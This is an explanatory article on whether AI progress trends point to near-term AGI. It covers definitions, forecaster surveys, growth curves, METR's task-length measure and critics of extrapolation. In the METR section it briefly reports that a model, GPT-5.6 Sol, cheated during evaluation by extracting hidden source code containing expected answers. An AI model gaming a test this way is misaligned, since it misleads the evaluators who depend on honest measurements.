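# Arguments from technological trajectory for and against near-term artificial general intelligence

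## What AGI, a trajectory and a plateau are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI system that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. One of the main disputes about AI is whether AGI is near. People who think it is near usually argue from trajectory. They say that AI systems have improved fast for years and will reach human level within years rather than decades if they keep improving at that pace. The usual reply is that researchers have seen promising methods improve before, announced that general intelligence was near, and then watched progress stall because the methods had reached their limits. Others accept the trend but still expect AGI to take a long time. The dispute depends on what people mean by AGI, what can be inferred about future growth from past growth, and what it would mean for a method to reach its limit.

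### What counts as AGI

The word "general" distinguishes AGI from systems that do one thing. The chess computer that beat the reigning world champion could not play checkers, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes. Nobody disputes that AGI has to be broader than that, but how much broader is less settled, and forecast dates differ by decades depending on the answer.

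AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" exists once machines can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. Neither milestone requires anyone to deploy the machines. The latest survey went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, the surveyed researchers gave a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone by 2042 and the second by 2098.

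The 56-year gap is odd because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report mostly drafted by language models, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a later date, but it does not match AI Impacts' wording. Portfolio reports that the survey team finds the reason unclear and thinks differences in definition and question format may contribute. Between 2016 and 2024, the survey's date for high-level machine intelligence moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042. Switching from one milestone to the other changes the date by about three times as much.

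The forecasting platform Metaculus also runs two questions on when general AI will arrive, one with an easier target than the other. The conditions for the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), include passing a Turing test (passing for a human in typed conversation), scoring well on the mathematics part of a US college entrance exam, and playing the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* well. In late October 2025 the forecasters' median was October 2027 for this question and June 2033 for the harder one, which asks about a "general" system. Metaculus's question list of 26 July 2026 shows August 2028 and October 2032. The harder target does not fit most people's idea of AGI well. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* objects that it is too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind, and also too loose because a system could meet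 it without being able to do most remote jobs.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter definition: AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, said 2047. Different people answered the Metaculus question, so the gap between its dates and these may not be due entirely to the definition.

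Some of the earliest dates in circulation are for milestones other than AGI. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 is for an "automated coder", AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A system could meet that standard and still fail at much of what people do. The title of a November 2026 update from the same group, listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), places an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, a period when AI speeds up its own development so much that years of advances happen within months.

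Another approach grades systems on a scale instead of setting a single threshold. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people to produce a score from 0% to 100%. Sarma and colleagues note that GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with severe weakness in long-term memory. Such scores make it possible to plot a trajectory towards AGI, though equal gains in score are not necessarily equally hard to achieve. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and that speed of adaptation to new tasks would be a better thing to measure.

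### Exponential and logistic growth

In this dispute, a trajectory is the direction and speed at which a measure changes over time, such as a test score or the length of task a system can complete. Extrapolation extends the trajectory beyond the last data point, and the result depends on the kind of curve one assumes.

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. The formula is f(t) = A × exp(kt), where A is the starting value and k is the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 / k, or roughly 0.693 / k, and it stays the same however large the quantity becomes. Ten doublings multiply the quantity by 1,024, and twenty multiply it by about a million. On a logarithmic scale the curve is a straight line, which is why forecasters like to plot progress that way and extend the line.

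The logistic curve, the standard S-curve, starts out the same way and then flattens:

f(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here L is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. The inflection point, t0, is the moment of fastest absolute growth. At t0 the exponential term equals 1, so the value is L/2, half the ceiling.

The table compares a pure exponential, which doubles every year indefinitely, with a series that starts near 1, doubles every year at first, and has an inflection point at year 10 and a ceiling of 1,024.

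| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Shortfall of the logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.98 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 5.9% |
| 8 | 256 | 204.8 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 50% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 819.2 | 80% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 963.8 | 94% |

By year 6 the series has grown sixtyfold, but the two curves still differ by less than 6%, which ordinary measurement error could easily hide. By year 8 the gap is plain, and by year 14 the exponential is 17 times as high. In the last column, the percentage by which the logistic falls short of its matching exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has already reached. The bend therefore shows up only once the series has covered a fair part of the distance to the ceiling. Early data are even less useful for estimating how high the ceiling is. A second logistic curve with the same early growth,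 a ceiling 1,024 times as high and its inflection point at year 20 would stand at 16.0 in year 4, against 15.8 for the first.

Absolute gains are largest at the inflection point, when the proportional growth rate has already fallen to half its original value. Anyone who judges progress by the past year's gains will therefore be most impressed at that point.

Other curves besides these two can also fit a run of good data. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) cites an example from 1960, when von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. A hyperbola of this type grows faster than any exponential, because its doubling time keeps shrinking, and it goes to infinity on a definite date, which in their fit was Friday, 13 November 2026. But the percentage growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s. The record was long and the curve fitted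 it well, but nothing in the data showed that the process behind it would continue.

A plateau is a period in which a measure of progress stops rising or nearly stops. Scores on a test marked out of 100 have to level off as they approach 100, even if the systems taking it keep improving. Sarma and colleagues observe that scores on leading AI benchmarks often level off in this way within two years of the benchmark's release. A plateau on one test may therefore mean only that the test no longer has questions hard enough to measure further progress.

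### A local maximum

The logistic curve describes how growth might end without giving a reason. The picture that sceptics most often reach for is a hill. Imagine a climber in thick fog who can feel only the ground one step to either side, and who moves only if the step goes up. Along the path the heights are

1, 3, 6, 5, 2, 4, 9

The climber starts at the left, at height 1, and steps up to 3 and then to 6. The next point is lower, at 5, so the climb ends at 6. This is a local maximum, higher than the points on either side but lower than the 9 further along. The first step gained 2 and the second gained 3, so progress was speeding up until it stopped, and the stop could not have been predicted from the early gains.

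In the analogy, height is what AI systems can do, and each step is an improvement to the methods in use. To get from 6 to 9, the climber would first have to go down through 5 and 2, which means replacing methods that work with ones that work less well. A second climber who started at 4 would reach 9 in one step, but until then the first climber, at 6, would look more promising.

The picture shows that steady improvement can still lead to a dead end. It doesn't show whether AI is on the wrong hill or where AGI lies. If AGI is at height 5, the first climber passes it on the way up. Researchers are also less blind than the climber, because different groups can try several slopes at once and move when one starts producing results. The local-maximum argument therefore needs evidence about current methods, not just the general possibility of getting stuck.

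### Three claims that people run together

"AI will hit a wall" can mean at least three things: that progress will slow, that it will continue but stop short of AGI, or that it will continue but AGI is a long way off. The curves in the table show how these differ.

If AGI lies at 900 on that scale, the exponential reaches it late in year 9 and the logistic late in year 12, so a severe slowdown delays AGI by three years. If AGI lies at 1,100, the exponential reaches it shortly after year 10, but the logistic never does because its ceiling is 1,024. The two thresholds are close together, and the data up to year 6 would look identical in both cases. If AGI lies at one million, even the exponential, which has no ceiling and never slows, takes 20 years to reach it.

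Each claim requires different evidence. A bend in the measured trend supports the first claim, but it does not establish the second without separate evidence of how high the ceiling is. The third can be true even if the trend stays perfectly straight on a logarithmic plot, so evidence that the trend is holding cannot refute it. Assessing the third claim requires an estimate of the remaining distance to AGI.

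A ceiling on present methods also does not imply that AGI will arrive late. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press report, covers a survey of 103 AI researchers that the online publication Cybernews ran in early October 2026. About 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. These shares total more than 100%, so at least 18% of the sample held both views. The survey is small and may not represent the field, but someone who expects the breakthrough soon can consistently hold both views.

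### Two paradigms, and the booms and winters

A paradigm is the family of methods that a field works with, and AI has had two that matter here. In the first, symbolic AI, programmers write down facts and rules, and the program reasons by applying the rules or searching through possible moves. The programmers must therefore be able to state what the system should do. In the second, deep learning, a training procedure gradually adjusts the many numbers in a neural network, called parameters, so that the network makes fewer errors on examples, without anyone writing the rules. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are neural networks that first learn to predict the next piece of text across enormous collections of writing. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of their improvement has come from scaling, which means using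 more computation, data and parameters with broadly the same method. The local-maximum argument is about the paradigm as a whole. Although training a network is itself a sort of hill-climbing, the argument does not depend on any single training run getting stuck.

Both sides look for support in the history of AI, which alternates between booms and "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fell after AI had failed to deliver what its promoters promised. A winter often coincides with a plateau in what AI systems can do, but either can happen without the other. The dates of the winters are approximate.

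- **1956 to the early 1970s:** first boom, mostly symbolic, after a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name.
- **1974 to 1980:** first winter.
- **1980 to 1987:** second boom, built on expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) and on Japan's Fifth Generation computer project.
- **1987 to 1993:** second winter.
- **1990s and 2000s:** quieter commercial success on specific problems such as speech recognition, while many researchers avoided talk of human-level AI.
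- **2012:** a deep neural network wins a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the deep-learning boom begins.
- **2022 to the present:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November 2022. It reaches 100 million users within two months, and the boom that followed was still running in October 2026.

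## The case that current trends lead to AGI soon

In its strongest form, the argument from trajectory has four premises:

1. Some measure of AI progress tracks the abilities that AGI would need.
2. That measure has risen steadily for years.
3. Nothing now known will stop the rise soon.
4. The level that counts as AGI is close enough for the line to reach it within years.

If all four are true, AGI is years away rather than decades. People can accept the argument without understanding intelligence or naming the inventions that will produce AGI, which is much of its appeal.

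The argument depends most on the third premise, that the trend will continue. Data can settle the second premise. An error in the first or fourth often matters less than one would expect, because a quantity that doubles every four months makes up a tenfold error in about 13 months. Growth can't make up for an error in the third premise in the same way, and past data support that premise only weakly, because a logistic curve looks exponential at first. The premise is easier to defend because it requires the trend to last only a few more years.

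### From computer hardware to scaling

The oldest measure is computing power. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, because engineers understood its job well enough to imitate it. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the same work. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. He extended the trend in computer prices and expected that cheap machines of that power would arrive in the 2020s and make human-level AI possible.

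Moravec's hardware forecast held up well. A top gaming graphics card from 2025 performs roughly 10^14 arithmetic operations per second, though these are not quite the same unit as his instructions. But computing power is only an input, and matching the brain's computing power does not provide a way to build AGI with it. Ray Kurzweil's later version of the argument, in which a succession of S-curves keeps computing power growing, has the same problem.

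Extrapolating from scaling narrows that gap by relating the input to a result. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a language model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, falls smoothly as training computation C grows, roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05). Ten times the computation therefore reduces the loss by about 11%. With this relationship, developers could estimate the loss from a large training run before paying for it.

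An extrapolation also needs the growth rate of the input. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly factors: 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for algorithms that need less computation to reach the same performance. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, so what they call effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They think this growth could continue to the end of the decade without major blockers, which would raise effective compute by a factor of about 1,000. They consider it equally possible that the current paradigm will reach its natural limits by then.

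Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is the best-known argument of this type. It compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student, and argues that another jump of that size could plausibly produce AGI by 2027. The argument relies heavily on this comparison, because one can't tell from a lower loss which jobs a model can do. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute produces linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or something in between.

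### How METR measures task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure in March 2025 that is easier to relate to work. It asks how long a task would take a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which has six steps:

1. Collect tasks that a program can grade automatically. The suite that METR used in early 2026 had about 230, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they would take a person anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours.
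2. Pay human experts to attempt the tasks, and take the geometric mean of their successful times. Where no reliable time exists, estimate one.
3. Run the model several times on each task and mark every attempt as a pass or a fail.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the logarithm of the human time.
5. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's time horizon.
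6. Plot the horizons of many models against their release dates, on a logarithmic scale, and fit a straight line. Its slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in step 4 is an S-curve, but it describes one model across tasks of different lengths rather than progress over time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

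Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, close to what METR's figures imply for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its 80% horizon is then about 1.2 hours. The formula gives it a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task and a 17% chance of completing a task that takes a month of full-time work. The 17% figure extrapolates well beyond the data, because none of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours.

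A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being about 50% on each. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

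| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first three values come from METR's January 2026 release of a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled 7.7 times in 35 months, or about once every 4.5 months.

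METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on how far back the included models go. With models going back to 2019, the horizon doubles about every seven months. METR's January release gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. SmarterX's *AI Just Crossed a Major Threshold for Autonomous Work (And It's Accelerating)* reports the 89-day figure as the current doubling time. That figure is the least certain of the three because it is based on the fewest models over the shortest span.

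In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the fitting step. The software had penalized large values of β, which made all the curves too shallow and raised the 50% point for the strongest models. Removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The January values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 in the table predate the correction.

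Measurement has become harder since then. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the suite it used for Mythos Preview. In June it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how it counted cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. According to METR's summary of that evaluation (2026), the model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same setup.

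The series is good evidence for the second premise. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects a logistic fit because it has seen no slowdown and because early data cannot show where a ceiling is. But if so, the data also cannot show that the ceiling is far away.

### Extending the line to a month of work

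A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, so reaching a month requires growth by a factor of 13.9, or log2(13.9) = 3.8 doublings. At 80% success, its horizon was a little over one hour, so reaching a month takes about seven doublings. The table counts forward from February 2026.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Month-long tasks at 50% | Month-long tasks at 80% |
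|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 | October 2027 |
| 4 months | 8-fold | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 131 days | 7-fold | June 2027 | August 2028 |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | April 2028 | March 2030 |

The four-month row matches the estimate that Daniel Kokotajlo adopted in the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, down from 5.5 months. His colleague Eli Lifland chose 4.5 months. The last column assumes that the 80% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon, which fits METR's finding that the two trends are very similar.

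Errors in the starting point move the dates less than the choice of doubling time does. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions. That is one doubling, so an error of that size moves the dates by three to seven months. The March correction moved them by about one month. Choosing the slowest doubling time instead of the fastest moves the first set of dates by 15 months and the second by 29.

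On some software tasks, models may already be past the one-month mark. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimated that by 1 March 2026, publicly available models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on large tasks whose results are easy to check. It assumed a budget similar to the cost of a human doing the job, and estimated a much lower horizon at 90% reliability. Even if the estimate is right, those models were not AGI, so a model can have a month-long horizon on favourable tasks and still have large weaknesses elsewhere.

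### What has to be added to reach AGI

The extrapolation ends with a system that completes half of a set of month-long software tasks, but AGI requires much more breadth. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Someone arguing from trajectory can treat these gaps as delays only if the other domains improve at the same rate as software. A domain where horizons are 100 times shorter would then be 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years at four months per doubling.

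There is reason to doubt that the trend will hold for work that no program can grade. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, and it requires a quick and reliable way to recognise success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest capability update, includes tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

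Ordinary jobs also depend on context. METR compares models with newcomers, such as new hires or freelancers, rather than employees who know the project. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses company data to estimate that on real work, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He estimates that the horizons people infer from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times as long. If that gap stayed constant, horizons on real work would remain about five doublings behind those inferred from benchmarks, though Naam thinks the gap is growing.

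Forecasting AGI from this trend also requires deciding where on the scale AGI lies. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, extend the seven-month trend to 2030 and conclude that AI will be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4. They caution that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. The trend also predicts only the length of tasks AI can complete, and nobody knows how to convert a 5,000-fold increase in length into a multiple of capability. Even for the narrower milestone of an automated coder, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. Kokotajlo had earlier cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needed from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. That change removes 1.6 doublings,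 or about six months, from the forecast without any change in the trend.

Many people who expect AGI soon therefore extend the trend line only to the point where AI can do AI research, and expect the faster research to supply whatever is still missing. This makes METR's focus on software and machine learning less of a problem, because AI research needs those skills. It also adds the assumption that progress on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to choosing research directions, where success is slow to confirm.

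### Dated predictions

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, argued for extrapolation in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025). He compared people who dismissed AI because of its current mistakes with those who dismissed Covid-19 in early 2020, when case numbers were small but doubling. FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) calls this habit "exponential blindness". Even specialists can be too cautious. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher made forecasts in mid-January 2026 and found a month later that the ones about software engineering already looked much too conservative.

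The first of Schrittwieser's three predictions was that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. At 50% success on METR's tasks, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February, months early. At 80% success, even Mythos Preview reached only about four hours, according to Naam. Whether the prediction came true depends on the success rate required, and 50% is a generous standard for being able to do a day's work.

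His second prediction was that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. That deadline has not passed, but one recent test is discouraging. On 2 November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of long, realistic tasks from 11 fields. The Turkish press report *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, published by Tamindir, says that the best system, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks and that every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some scores, including Opus 5.5's, but they do not explain the results in law. Schrittwieser had relied partly on OpenAI's GDPval, which tests models on single pieces of work and on which leading models were already close to professionals. His third prediction, that models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027, is still open.

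Anthropic as a company takes a similar view. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it said that the length of tasks AI can handle was doubling roughly every four months and that, if the trend holds, AI could handle tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. This is close to the result in the extrapolation table. The statement is conditional and concerns task length, so it is weaker than a forecast of AGI in 2027.

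The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which has recently shifted its attention from task length to the speed of AI research. It was influenced most by METR's investigation inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. It also saw no sign of major obstacles in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months, though it was not confident in that conclusion.

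This is the most direct support for the third premise, and outsiders cannot check most of it. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in computation did not cause it, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam summarises, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

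Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's figures that AI progress has sped up by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model. Unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which roughly means that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such a system would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks, a higher standard than most definitions of AGI.

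They reach these dates in several ways. Extrapolating models' "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate, gives July or September 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI can automate gives late 2027, and extending workers' reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. The group's main model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. Several of these methods depend on evidence from one company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The group published quickly and acknowledges that the modelling may contain errors. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

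Others who take the trend seriously have changed their forecasts less. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the update was in the right direction, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody acts to slow development.

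## The case that progress climbs towards a local maximum

People who think AI is climbing towards a local maximum can accept every measurement in the trend. They reject the first premise of the argument from trajectory, that what is measured tracks the abilities AGI would need. Success on part of a problem is progress towards the whole only if continued improvement on that part would eventually solve the rest. On this view, anyone who extends the trend to AGI has to show that it would.

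A steadily rising average score can hide an ability that isn't improving at all. Suppose that AGI needs ten abilities and that an annual test reports the average score across them. Over two years, nine of the abilities climb from 20 to 60 to 100, while the tenth stays at zero. The average rises from 18 to 54 to 90, and extending that straight line predicts a score of 100 a little over three months later. But the average will stay at 90 until somebody works out how to produce the tenth ability, and the three scores can't be used to predict how long that will take.

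### The first-step fallacy

*A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) describes the "first-step fallacy" as the belief that researchers had been "inching along a continuum" towards AI since their first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counted as progress. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took the term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the belief to crediting "the first monkey that climbed a tree" with progress towards a Moon landing. Climbing does bring the monkey a few metres closer to the Moon, but that doesn't show that climbing can lead to a landing.

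Dreyfus had been arguing along these lines since the 1960s. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, he sorted intelligent activity into four areas and judged how far digital computers could get in each.

| Area | Examples | Prospects for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Good |
| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, routine proofs | Good |
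| Complex formal | Chess, Go, harder proofs | Slight |
| Non-formal | Riddles, translation in context, recognising distorted patterns | None |

Dreyfus based the division on three human abilities. People keep a vague awareness of things outside their attention, tell what is essential from what isn't, and tolerate ambiguity. He thought digital programs could do none of these because they work through explicit, separate steps. Success at checkers therefore gave no grounds for expecting success at conversation, which would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who got mercury out of what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. Physicists eventually made gold from other metals, but only by altering atomic nuclei.

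Dreyfus's forecast was about half right. Symbolic programs did stall on language and perception, as he predicted. But computers now translate between hundreds of languages and beat the best Go players, using neural networks that run on digital hardware. Dreyfus had found a real limit of programs built from explicit rules, but he attributed it to digital computers in general. Later critics risk making the same mistake, because it is much easier to see where today's systems fail than to predict which future systems will fail there too.

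Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, applied the fallacy to deep learning in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She pointed out that people had hailed IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 each as a first step towards general AI. She wrote that the unexpected obstacle had always been common sense. She also gave a reason to doubt that difficulty forms a single scale. Computers had mastered Go, which is very hard for people, but charades, which people find easy, was still far beyond any AI system in 2021.

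That point applies to METR's chart, which ranks tasks by how long they take a person. A model can progress from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of 12 hours and still fail at something a person does in seconds. Mitchell left open whether more layers and more training data would produce understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing. Her argument puts the burden of proof on forecasters, who could still meet it.

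### The ladder and the wall

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of its best-known critics, both compare current AI to a ladder built to reach the Moon. In their comparison, unlike the climber on the hill, someone on the ladder can keep gaining height without ever going down, and a chart of their height over time would look excellent, but they will never reach the Moon. The two disagree about what to build instead, as LeCun wants to abandon the symbols of early AI and Marcus wants to combine them with neural networks. Their agreement that current AI will fall short is weaker evidence than it looks, because each thinks the other has misidentified what is missing.

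Marcus made his most famous case in March 2022, months before ChatGPT, in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). His main claims were these:

- Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as comprehension.
- They are observations that may stop holding, and scaling was perhaps already reaching its limits on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.
- Neural networks are unreliable in unfamiliar situations and struggle even with arithmetic.
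- Progress will probably require hybrids of neural networks and symbol manipulation.

As evidence, he cited failures such as GPT-3's continuation of a story in which somebody adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's version, the person drinks it and dies. He also cited a 2021 contest in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time.

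Marcus graded the article himself in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, marking nearly every claim as still true or still pending. He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress", including GPT-4, and accepted that scaling had helped. He would have softened the original title slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all of them.

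Results from later models have weakened the claims about reasoning most. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated. The suggestion that deep learning was near its limits in 2022 also looks wrong, given how far METR's time horizons have risen since.

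But developers got there partly by adding reinforcement learning and letting models write out long chains of reasoning before answering, not only by training bigger networks to predict words. Marcus's narrower claim, that scaling up word prediction would not be enough, has held up better than the claim in his title. METR's results also give some support to the complaint about reliability, since its time horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%.

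Other items on the list are poor tests of a ceiling. Geoffrey Hinton, another deep-learning pioneer, predicted in 2016 that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years, and Marcus was right that it had replaced none of them by 2024. But whether a hospital replaces a radiologist also depends on cost, regulation and liability. The claim about hybrids is difficult to score because Marcus counts retrieval, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers, as a symbolic technique. If that is enough to make a system a hybrid, he was right about where the field would go. But developers would then have got there by adding parts to their existing method, which is hard to reconcile with his view that AI needs a paradigm shift.

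Marcus's *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* still held that scaling had reached diminishing returns and that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* takes a position between his and the optimists', saying that AI "has neither gone to the moon nor has it hit a wall" but has become a bit more useful every month for years. That description seems fair, but progress towards a local maximum could also be steady, so it doesn't settle whether current methods can lead to AGI.

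### The "Bear Case"

A more radical version denies that there has been much relevant progress at all. In *A Bear Case*, a widely discussed post on the forum LessWrong, Thane Ruthenis (2025) predicted that language models would keep improving but that none of the known ways of improving them would lead to AGI. Ruthenis gave this overall picture about an 80% chance of being right.

In the post's account of the apparent progress, a language model is good at problems whose solutions appear in its training data and at problems very close to those. These problems are scattered, so the model can succeed at one task and fail at another that any person would find equally easy. Larger models and more reinforcement learning extend this competence to more problems, mostly where a program can check the answer. Long original work takes the model far from all of these problems, and it loses track of the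 task. Newer models get further before that happens, which makes them more useful and more convincing. In the discussion below the post, Ruthenis said that the models had shown "no new fundamental capability advances" since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

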